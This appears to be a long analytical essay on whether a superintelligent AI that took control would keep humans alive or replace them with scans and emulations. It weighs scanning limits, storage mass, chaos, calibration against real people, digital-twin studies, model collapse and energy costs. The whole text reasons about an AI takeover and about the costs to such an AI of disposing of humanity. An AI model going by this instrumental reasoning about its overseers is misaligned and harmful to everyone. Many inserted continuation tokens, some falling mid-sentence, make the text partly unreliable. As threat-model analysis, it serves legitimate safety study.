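No harmless method can image individual synapses, because they are too small. The gap in a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, but only at the surface of the tissue or through very thin slices. Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, soaks tissue in a gel that swells, in one version to about 24 times its original size, which makes the detail large enough for a light microscope. But it only works on preserved tissue, not a living brain. X-rays penetrate further, but the dose needed for fine detail damages tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging is safe, but even the sharpest scans of brain activity blur together hundreds or thousands of neurons.

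Activity, on the other hand, exists only in a living brain, most of which is hard to image. Brain tissue scatters light, so the best microscopes reach only about 1.3 millimetres deep, and they warm the tissue. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but only at two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals.

An AI limited to such methods couldn't scan someone and then check the result against the same person. It would have to do its tests beforehand, and if it botched the scan, it would lose that person's information for good.

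### Which limits could a superintelligence pass?

Much of the difficulty is speed and money. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image one mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so the same microscopes would need nearly 10,000 years. More microscopes would solve this, and a superintelligence that controlled its own factories could presumably build them. Chemically fixed tissue can be stored in the meantime.

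Scattered light, heat and radiation damage are physical limits on some ways of scanning a living brain. An AI might avoid them with tiny implanted sensors, but nobody knows whether it could monitor all 86 billion neurons this way without harming the person.

Quantum mechanics imposes a limit that no instrument can avoid. The no-cloning theorem rules out any machine that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. To see why, suppose a machine copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, producing |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so if the machine receives the combined state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must produce

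(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

But two real copies of the combined state would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

These are different, so the machine has failed.

The theorem would matter only if memories or character depended on unknown quantum states. If brains work classically, as most neuroscientists assume, memories and character depend on larger-scale features, such as which synapses exist and how many receptors each one has. An AI could copy those features without copying the brain's quantum state, just as a photocopier reproduces the letters on a page without copying the quantum state of the ink. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that thought does rely on quantum effects in neurons, but this is a minority view. Even if he were right, the theorem would rule out only exact copies, and an AI that wants to know what someone would say may not need one.

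### How much would everyone's scan weigh?

Estimates of the amount of data vary enormously. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter asking a future AI to spare us, claims that the information about humans would fit in "several milligrams of computational matter" able to store exabytes (an exabyte is 10<sup>18</sup> bytes). In an online discussion of similar arguments, a commenter put humanity's genomes and connectomes at "a few yotta bytes", which is a few million exabytes.

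A rough sum can decide between them. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 100 to 1,000 trillion, with about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone, so take 200 trillion. For each synapse, the scan has to record which neuron it leads to. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes 37 bits, since log<sub>2</sub>(86 billion) is about 36.3. The scan also needs the synapse's strength. In 2015 the neuroscientist Thomas Bartol and his colleagues found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in rat brain tissue, which takes another 5 bits. Then

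200 trillion synapses × 42 bits ≈ 8.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits ≈ 1 petabyte per person

1 petabyte × 8 billion people ≈ 8 yottabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar answer by a different method. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

DNA is a convenient medium for estimating how much this storage would weigh, because it is very compact and people have already stored files in it. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the DNA needed to store one person's connectome would weigh about 5 milligrams, and everyone's together about 40 tonnes, roughly as much as a loaded lorry. At DNA's theoretical limit of two bits per letter, the total would be under 20 kilograms.

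The commenter's estimate of a few yottabytes therefore still seems right, although the true figure could be several times higher. Turchin's milligrams are about right for one person, but eight billion people would need about 40 tonnes. His exabytes are also too few, because two exabytes divided among everyone alive is 250 megabytes each. That would hold whatever is distinctive about a person's genome, plus letters and photographs, but not nearly all the data for a brain. Even a better storage medium couldn't fit everyone into a few milligrams, because five milligrams of carbon contain about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> atoms, and each would have to hold more than 200,000 bits. Turchin is still right that storing the data would take few resources, since 40 tonnes is a trivial amount of matter for an AI that controls a planet.

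The total grows if the AI doesn't know which details matter and keeps the raw images. Raw images of one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres take up at least 2 zettabytes (2,000 exabytes), around two million times as much as the finished map. Storing them for everyone would take about 74 million tonnes of DNA at the 2017 density. The best compression might reduce this to some 600,000 tonnes. Even without compression, the archive would weigh less than the people, who weigh very roughly 400 million tonnes in total. Running the scans as emulations would require computing power as well as storage.

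### What a scan of individuals leaves out

Eight billion separate scans would not capture all of humanity, because relationships and institutions exist partly outside individual brains. Scans of two spouses would include their memories of each other, but not the conversation they would have had that evening. A court consists of its judges and clerks, but also its files, building, unwritten customs, and undecided cases.

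An AI could copy the files and survey the building too, so this is mainly a reason to scan more than people's bodies. Timing is a harder problem. If the AI scanned a judge in March and her clerk in June, the scanned clerk would remember three months of work that the scanned judge had not done. To capture a working institution, the AI would have to scan everyone involved at nearly the same moment, or keep track of what changed between scans.

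No scan can include what people have not yet done. A novelist's brain may contain a plan for her last chapter, and a good enough scan would preserve it. But the chapter doesn't exist yet, and she might change her mind while writing it. To read it, the AI would have to simulate her or let her finish the book.

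## Could a simulation tell an AI what living people would?

A simulation of the novelist would produce a last chapter, but it might not be the one she would have written. The online essay *AI Needs Us?* argues from this kind of gap that an AI that wanted to know as much as possible would have to keep humans alive, because a model of humanity can never match the original. Similarly, a street map leaves out almost everything in a city, and only the city itself would be a complete map.

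The comparison with maps is a weak argument, because a simulation might be more like a recording of a song, which may be all that a listener wants. The essay's stronger support comes from Kolmogorov complexity, computational irreducibility and chaos, which are precise ideas that do limit what anyone can predict.

### Why people might be unpredictable

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A list of a million rolls of a fair ten-sided die takes about 415 kilobytes (3.32 bits per roll) and almost certainly can't be shortened. The essay suggests that a human life is like the die rolls, and that a description of someone's every moment and thought might have to be as long as the life itself.

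In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. Many of his examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change colour together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, every cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

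Wolfram shows that some rules allow a shortcut. Under Rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid block of 1,001 black cells therefore loses a cell at each end in every step, so we can tell without running the rule that the block will vanish at step 501. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. If the first row has a single black cell, the column below it runs black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a way to get the millionth colour without working through the rows above it. The essay suggests that human society may also lack a shortcut.

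In a chaotic system, tiny errors about the start grow into large errors later. Billiard balls are the usual example. Because they are round, a ball that arrives slightly off course leaves the collision much further off course. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, gives the growth as

Δθ<sub>N</sub> ≈ (*l*/*R*)<sup>N</sup> Δθ<sub>0</sub>

Here Δθ<sub>0</sub> is the initial error in the ball's direction, Δθ<sub>N</sub> is the error after *N* collisions, *l* is the distance between collisions, and *R* is the ball's radius. If the radius is 3 centimetres and the balls roll 90 centimetres between collisions, each collision multiplies the error by 30. An error of a billionth of a radian becomes 0.7 radians, or about 42 degrees, after six collisions, and after the seventh the ball could be going in any direction. Measuring the first shot 30 times more accurately would extend the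 prediction by only one collision.

The physicist Michael Berry worked out how small a disturbance is enough to change the outcome of a series of collisions. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, the outcome of a billiard shot after six or seven collisions depends on the gravity of the people standing around the table. *AI Needs Us?* adds that by the 56th collision it depends on an electron ten billion light years away. That figure probably applies to gas molecules rather than billiard balls. Gizmodo and a note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory both give about 60 collisions between molecules, though Palmer gives about 50 for billiard balls. Either way, molecules in air collide so often that they soon become unpredictable. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) calculates that the path of a single molecule loses its physical meaning after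 about ten nanoseconds.

Better instruments might not help, even in principle. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) finds that the quantum uncertainty in a ball's position also grows with each collision, until it is undetermined which ball it will hit next. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) suggests that similar reasoning could apply to the molecules in an experimenter's brain, and so to the experimenter's decisions. It isn't clear how often this would change what someone does, because a nerve signal involves so many molecules that their random movements mostly average out. But someone torn between two choices could plausibly go either way, and such differences would add up over several years.

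### What a simulation could still do

Something can be easy to copy even if its high Kolmogorov complexity makes it hard to compress. A computer copies a file of dice rolls as easily as a file of the digits of pi. By the previous section's estimate, the wiring of one person's brain takes about a petabyte to describe, which an AI could store.

Nor would the AI have to store everything the person might go on to do. If an emulation's behaviour follows from its starting state, the rules by which it runs, and whatever reaches it from outside (including any random numbers), then, apart from a small constant,

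*K*(later life) ≤ *K*(scan) + *K*(rules) + *K*(inputs)

where *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The scan and the rules are the AI's to keep, and it could choose the inputs.

If a brain is computationally irreducible, an AI can't find out what it will do without going through each step. An emulation does go through each step, as the brain does. Keeping a novelist alive wouldn't be any more of a shortcut, since the AI would have to wait for her to write the chapter. Irreducibility therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer her living brain to an emulation of it.

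Many questions can be answered without computing the whole process anyway. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld took the 256 simplest cellular automata, grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, and replaced each block with a single cell, which loses detail. For each automaton, they looked for a new rule that, when run on the grouped starting row, would give the same result as running the original rule and grouping the cells at the end. They found one for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, makes a seemingly random pattern. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a block is coloured black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, whose block of 1,001 cells we could predict without running it.

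Simplifying 240 of the rules is weaker evidence than it seems. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, only one of the rules, number 110, had been proved irreducible, and its simplest blurred version turns everything white after one step, which is a correct but uninformative prediction. Rule 30 was among the 16 that they couldn't simplify at all. So a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable in outline, but the outline may not be useful. For people, some outline predictions clearly are useful. Insurers can estimate fairly well how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which.

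Similarly, chaos can make details unpredictable while leaving broader outcomes predictable. *Prediction* (2010) notes that nobody can predict the path of any of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in an office beyond a few collisions, but the office's temperature is easy to predict. According to the PPPL note, a butterfly might make it rain on six days in July instead of seven, but it can't make it snow in New York in July.

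An AI could simulate people many times with slightly different starting conditions and count how often each result occurs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives an example in which 15 frictionless balls start at random places in the left half of a table, and the question is whether most of them will be back there after 20 seconds. An exact answer for one particular start would require extraordinarily precise measurements, but anyone with a computer can simulate thousands of random starts and count how often most of the balls end up on the left. According to the paper, this method works poorly for very rare outcomes.

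Rare outcomes are also the essay's answer to anyone who thinks a rough simulation would do. It warns that an unexpected invention or cultural shift could throw off the AI's model. Suppose that some invention appears in only one human history out of 10,000. If the AI simulated 100,000 histories, it would see the invention about ten times. If it kept humanity alive and watched, it would see one history and almost certainly miss it. (This assumes that the simulated histories are realistic, which is a separate problem.)

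Chaos prevents the AI from learning exactly what particular people would have done. Suppose it runs a novelist's emulation 1,000 times to see how she would write her next chapter, and 700 of the chapters end with a wedding. It can conclude that she had about a 70% chance of ending it with a wedding, give or take 1.5 percentage points, but not which chapter she would have written. The AI loses nothing if it only wants to know what novelists like her tend to write, but it has to let her live if it wants to read her actual next book.

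### The digits of pi

A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* objected that the essay's reasoning would also apply to pi. The only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to build ever larger computers and compute pi forever, perhaps using the atoms in human bodies. An AI could always learn more from humans, as it could from pi, but that doesn't show that the learning is worth the resources it uses.

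The author replied that a superintelligence must value learning about increasingly complex things, so it would prefer humans to pi. Pi does have low Kolmogorov complexity, but by that measure dice rolls are also more complex than people, which is why Alexander worried that an AI with this preference would replace us with static. The author could say that the AI will prefer a richer kind of complexity that dice rolls lack. This may be true of some AIs, but it would depend on their goals, and information theory gives no reason to expect it.

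### How would the AI know that its simulation was right?

Calibration is a more serious problem for the replacement argument. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI that can simulate people still needs the originals to check the simulations against.

Suppose that people become more cautious for some months after a serious illness because of a hormone, and that the AI's scans miss this effect. Every emulation would then be too bold after an illness. The AI might never notice, because the emulations would agree with one another and would feel perfectly normal to themselves, if they felt anything. Running more of them wouldn't help. If the AI estimates people's average caution from *m* emulations, its expected squared error is

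*b*<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>/*m*

where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance between emulations and *b* is the bias, the error they all share. With a billion emulations the second term almost disappears, but *b* is as large as before. To find it, the AI has to compare the emulations with people.

How many people would it need? The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample, so a hundred times as many people make it only ten times smaller. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 50/√*n* percentage points:

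| People in the sample | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 points |

With 10,000 people, the AI could detect almost any bias larger than about one percentage point. Adding the rest of humanity would reduce an error of half a point to almost nothing, but few decisions depend on a difference that small.

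If scanning kills, the AI could still run a randomized trial by scanning a random half of 20,000 people, then putting the emulations and the survivors through the same experiences. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.7 points. The trial would show whether emulations behave like people on average, but not whether the emulated woman from Lagos has the original woman's memories. To test that, the AI could question the woman before the scan and ask the emulation the same questions afterwards.

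People differ, so 10,000 of them might not include enough of every kind. If the AI wanted 1,000 people from each of 1,000 languages or ways of life, it would need a million people, or 0.0125% of those now alive. If it cared about a condition that affects one person in a million, it could select from the 8,000 people who have it, and it still wouldn't need everyone else.

Simulations of large societies are harder to check. A few thousand people in a reserve have no stock exchanges or big cities, so they would be little use for testing a simulation of a financial crisis. Keeping everyone alive would help, but the AI would still have only one world economy to study. The commenter who raised calibration also imagined "physical simulations", with real people living on thousands of real planets under an artificial sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*. These would give the AI a proper sample of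 civilisations and would require a great many living humans, though not necessarily any of those alive today.

The AI might not need to keep a population going. If it had stored genomes and could build artificial cells and wombs, it could grow a few thousand people whenever it needed to check something. These people would be adequate for testing the effects of a hormone, but a poor guide to how people thought in the 2020s, because they would have learned their language and customs from machines. To check its simulations of present-day culture, the AI would do better to keep some people who had grown up in that culture.

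The commenter expected that an AI would no longer need humans once it had calibrated its simulations. The essay's author doubted that it could ever calibrate them successfully. The author could be right if the AI keeps asking new kinds of questions, since a simulation that predicts how people react to illness may still be wrong about how they grieve. But for most of these questions, the AI could use the same few thousand people again, or their children.

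### Simulated people today

Researchers already use language models to simulate real people and compare the simulations with the people themselves. These simulations are coarse. The models have learned from text what people tend to say, and they copy nothing from anyone's brain.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on society. The participants also filled in questionnaires, took part in five experiments, and played five economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and told it to answer new questions as that person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

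People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants answered again two weeks later, which gives a realistic ceiling. The results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, were as follows:

| Source of the answers | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model given age, sex and other demographics | 60.4% |
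| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions made without knowing anything about a person can score 59.3%, so the useful range is only about 20 points. The simulations that used both interviews and surveys covered two-thirds of that range, which is impressive for two hours of interviewing and some questionnaires.

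The simulations did worse on the economic games. In one of them, a player receives money and may give some to a stranger. A purely selfish player would keep it all, but many people share. The simulations behaved more like the purely selfish player than the participants did, and giving them the interviews didn't correct this. Their average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when the participants repeated the games.

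Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, criticised the interview study because its data were not public and outsiders couldn't tell how much the test questions overlapped with the interviews. The current version of the interview study describes a procedure for removing overlapping questions. Peng and colleagues also ran a tougher test using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A "digital twin" is a language model with one person's answers in its prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the twins' accuracy on questions left out of their prompts was about 0.72, or 0.88 of people's own accuracy in repeating their answers.

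Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, registered in advance, on the same people. These covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a job. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 means a perfect match. This was only slightly more than the 0.746 scored by a language model given only the person's demographics. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, so you could learn little from a twin about how its original differed from everyone else.

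The twins weren't much better on averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Asking about eight randomly chosen people would estimate the human mean about as well as asking all the twins, because a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of 1/√*n* standard deviations. Peng and colleagues round the eight to ten. An average study had about 700 participants, so sampling error can explain very little of the gap. The rest is bias, which adding more twins would not reduce.

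The interview study found much higher correlations than 0.20. This may be partly because its survey covers politics, religion and family, which people had talked about in their interviews, whereas many of the 19 studies used new material. The models also differed, and newer ones may do better. But both teams found that simulated people are too rational and too similar to one another.

A digital twin might get the right average score for the wrong reasons. If extraverted people say they are talkative, but twins say so regardless of their own extraversion, the question doesn't measure the same thing in both groups. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes invariance tests, which check for this problem, alongside the usual accuracy comparisons. An AI calibrating its simulations would have reason to use such tests as well as averages.

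### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate anyone's choices in psychology experiments. They further trained a language model, Llama 3.1, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments, and it still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task. It mostly predicted one choice at a time, given the person's real choices up to then. This is easier than simulating a whole session, in which early mistakes would affect everything after them.

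Critics doubt that Centaur simulates thinking at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring a human-like mind from human-like answers, since a system without such a mind could give the same answers.

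A superintelligence that only wanted to predict choices in experiments like these could ignore the critics, because a prediction is just as useful whatever produced it. But it would have difficulty using a model like Centaur to predict how people would behave after centuries in space, because those conditions would be unlike any in the data. Similarly, a tide table based on old records can be used to predict when high water will be next Tuesday, but not what would happen if the Moon came closer. An emulation would be more likely to predict people's behaviour correctly in new conditions, because it would contain the workings that produce that behaviour.

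### When simulations learn from simulations

An AI might also try to improve its simulated people by training them on what earlier simulated people did, but this can make them worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a process in which developers train a generative model on real data, then train each later model on synthetic text or images from the one before. Performance degrades over the generations, which researchers call model collapse.

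A simple case shows how the errors build up. Suppose the AI wants to know how cautious people are on average. It measures *n* real people, makes *n* simulated people with the average it found, throws away the real measurements, and measures the simulated people instead. It repeats this many times. Each round adds a new sampling error to the old ones, so after *g* rounds the variance of the estimate is

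*g* × σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*

Now suppose that the AI keeps the real measurements and adds each simulated batch to the pile. By round *g*, the newest batch is only 1/*g* of the data, so its error has 1/*g* of the effect and adds 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> as much variance. The total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*g*<sup>2</sup>) × σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*

The sum in brackets never exceeds π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the variance has grown by a factor of 100 for the AI that threw away its data and by a factor of 1.63 for the AI that kept its data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same limit for a wide class of statistical models.

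The simulated people would also become less varied, because small samples tend to miss the extremes. With samples of 100, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance between people is on average 1% too low. If the AI discards the real data and re-estimates the variance from 100 simulated people each time, then after 100 rounds the simulated people will have on average 37% of the original variance. The most unusual people will disappear first.

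Most of the experiments and proofs indicate that keeping real data helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replace real data, but finds that even 1% of real data changes the result. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, concludes that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero.

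Some of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) explains that some researchers use the word for errors that grow without limit, and others for any serious loss of quality. In the example above, there is certainly a loss, but the variance never grows beyond 1.64 times its original value.

In the replacement argument, the scans and records are the real data, so model collapse gives an AI a good reason to keep those, but not people. If it started a fresh emulation from the stored scan each time it had a question, no errors would pass from one emulation to the next. A long simulation of a society would be more vulnerable, because after a century everyone in it would be a simulated child of simulated parents, and there would be no scans to check them against. The AI would then have more use for a few living families whose children it could compare with the simulated ones.

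### What carries over to emulations

We can learn little about emulations from most of the faults of digital twins. A twin has to fill in whatever the person left out, as the language model trained on a diary would, and it often does so with stereotypes. An emulation wouldn't have those gaps, but a shortcut like the single voltage that fly modellers apply to every synapse could distort every human emulation in the same way. A twin's success at matching a person's survey answers also isn't evidence that anyone can copy a brain.

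The studies help show which questions would need an emulation. An interview and some questionnaires already predict many of a person's opinions, but they did not help predict how people would play games for money. A superintelligence with everyone's letters and messages could presumably predict opinions better, and if opinions were all it wanted, it might never have to scan a brain.

These findings also support the case for calibration. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how the twins would behave, and the experts mostly got it wrong. On questions held back from the original surveys, the twins had matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own. The researchers found the twins' weakness only because they could ask the same people new questions, so an AI that had kept only the old answers would still have believed the 88% figure.

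## Would scans and simulations cost less than keeping people alive?

An AI that wanted to keep testing its simulations against real people would have to feed and house those people. The fourth premise of the replacement argument is that scans and simulations would take fewer resources than this or pose less danger to the AI. Its four main options are to leave the Earth intact with everyone on it, move people into shelters and use the rest of the planet, run everyone as an emulation, or store everyone's scan without running any emulations.

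Storing scans would clearly take fewer resources than running emulations or keeping people alive. It is less clear whether emulations would take fewer resources than living people, because a detailed emulation could use far more power than a living body.

### Matter and sunlight

In his open letter, Turchin compares the matter needed to house humanity with the matter available to an AI. He puts the International Space Station at 300 tonnes for a crew of six, or 50 tonnes per person, and estimates that a more efficient design would need at least 10 tonnes per person. Space stations for everyone alive would weigh about 80 billion tonnes in total, which he rounds up to 100 billion. The Earth weighs 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> tonnes, 60 billion times as much. Turchin counts the Earth as half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so housing humanity would take less than one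 part in 100 billion of that matter.

The arithmetic is right, but ten tonnes is probably too low. The space station gets its food and spare parts from the Earth, and a habitat that had to grow its own food and recycle everything would be heavier. Even at 1,000 tonnes per person, though, humanity would still need only about one part in 750 million of the Earth's mass. For comparison, everyone's scans would weigh about 40 tonnes if the AI stored them in DNA.

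If the AI left the Earth intact, it would give up all the planet's material, and Turchin calls this the most expensive option. He adds that the Earth's gravity makes it hard to mine, so an AI might prefer asteroids. Pulling the Earth completely apart would take at least 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Pulling Mercury apart would take a little over an hour of the Sun's output. An AI that needed building material would therefore have good reason to start elsewhere, but it would eventually take the Earth apart too if it wanted all the material it could get.

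The Earth also takes up sunlight. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap in them to keep the Earth warm. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that passes through the gap is

π*R*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses this figure in an essay from 2024, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). He also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

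However, people need their energy as food. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, supplying the 100 watts a body uses takes 10,000 watts of light. A superintelligence might make food more efficiently, so keeping a sheltered person alive probably takes between 100 and 10,000 watts. Even at 10,000 watts each, eight billion people would need only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives.

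### How much power would an emulation use?

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, published a report on how many arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, a computer would need to perform per second to match the human brain. His estimates based on how neurons work ran from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and he thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) had assumed 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second in an early discussion of uploads.

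Carlsmith asked what it would take to do the brain's tasks as well as a brain does. A machine could do that without having anybody's memories, so his range is a low estimate for emulating a particular person. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimates the computing power needed for emulation itself, which rises steeply with the level of detail. If simple model neurons that either fire or don't are enough, an emulation needs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. If it has to follow the electrical currents in each neuron's branches, it needs 10<sup>22</sup>. Adding the cell's metabolism brings this to 10<sup>25</sup>, and following single molecules to 10<sup>43</sup>. No experiment has established which level would preserve someone's memories and character.

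How much power this takes depends on the hardware. Nvidia's B200, a chip designed for AI calculations, performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second at its peak and uses about 1,000 watts. Programs rarely reach that peak, and cooling takes additional power, so 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule is a reasonable rough estimate for current hardware. An emulation might get fewer operations per joule because it would have to move a lot of data.

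A superintelligence would presumably build better machines, but physics limits how good the ordinary kind can get. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Suppose that every operation erases 1,000 bits, and that the AI's machines use about three and a half times the minimum energy. They would then perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per joule, which is 100,000 times better than current chips. Both assumptions are guesses, but they are useful for seeing how the comparison changes.

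| Detail | Operations per second | Power with current chips | Power near Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 watts | 0.0001 watts |
| Carlsmith, central | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 kilowatt | 0.01 watts |
| Carlsmith, high | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 kilowatts | 1 watt |
| Simple neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 megawatt | 10 watts |
| Currents within neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 gigawatts | 100 kilowatts |
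| Metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 terawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>31</sup> watts | 10<sup>26</sup> watts |

With current chips, a living body uses less power than an emulation at every level in Sandberg and Bostrom's part of the table. Emulating everyone in enough detail to include the currents in their neurons would take about 460 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, so leaving the planet alone would take less. With machines near the limit, an emulation made of simple neurons uses a tenth as much power as a body, but one that includes the currents uses a thousand times as much as a body. Even counting the 10,000 watts for growing food, a body would use only a tenth as much power as the emulation with currents. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, one person would take about a quarter of the Sun's output.

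The cheaper option therefore depends on the fidelity the AI needs. Near the limit, the two cost the same at 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second if a body takes 100 watts, and at 10<sup>21</sup> if it takes 10,000. For everyone alive, the options compare as follows, with all the emulations on machines near the limit:

| What the AI keeps | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
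| The Earth, intact | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Emulations with currents within neurons | 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| People in shelters, with crops | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Emulations with simple neurons | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Stored scans | Almost none | Almost none |

An AI might get round Landauer's limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. *On eating the sun*, an online essay, explains that calculations then need not use up energy quickly. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that the maximum number of calculations a computer can do per second is proportional to its total energy, most of which is in its mass. With such machines, emulations could use very little energy, and matter would be the scarce resource rather than sunlight.

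This would also increase the amount of computing that a superintelligence would give up by leaving people the matter they use. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post about how many people would die if AIs seized power, assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform 10<sup>35</sup> operations per second and that a living person needs about eight tonnes. In one second, those eight tonnes could perform roughly 10<sup>39</sup> operations, which the commenter reckoned would take all the world's existing computers about three billion years. They could run 10<sup>17</sup> emulations at the level of currents within neurons. The figure is very speculative. Without reversible computing, and at the efficiency assumed above, the eight tonnes would give off tens of thousands of times as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun.

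### Paying only for the answers

The second table assumes that every emulation runs all the time, but an AI that wants information can switch one on when it has a question. If an emulation needs *N* operations per second, the hardware performs *e* operations per joule, and the emulation runs for a fraction *f* of the time, it uses less power than a body if

*f* × *N*/*e* < 100 watts

Suppose the AI needs to emulate the currents in the neurons of the woman in Lagos. Near Landauer's limit, a ten-minute interview with her emulation would use 60 million joules, as much as her body uses in a week. If the AI interviewed her less than once a week, the emulation would use less energy than keeping her alive, because she would need food whether or not the AI had questions for her. With current chips, the same interview would use as much energy as her body would in about 24 lifetimes of 80 years.

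This makes a stored scan, run occasionally, a very good way to look up facts about an individual. Living people are better when the AI wants to watch many of them for a long time, for example to calibrate a simulation of family life. The 10,000 people in the earlier examples would together use a megawatt, not counting losses in growing their food. Near the limit, a megawatt would run only ten emulations that model currents within neurons. A small living population could therefore use less power than emulations for some research that needs fine detail.

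### The cost of delay

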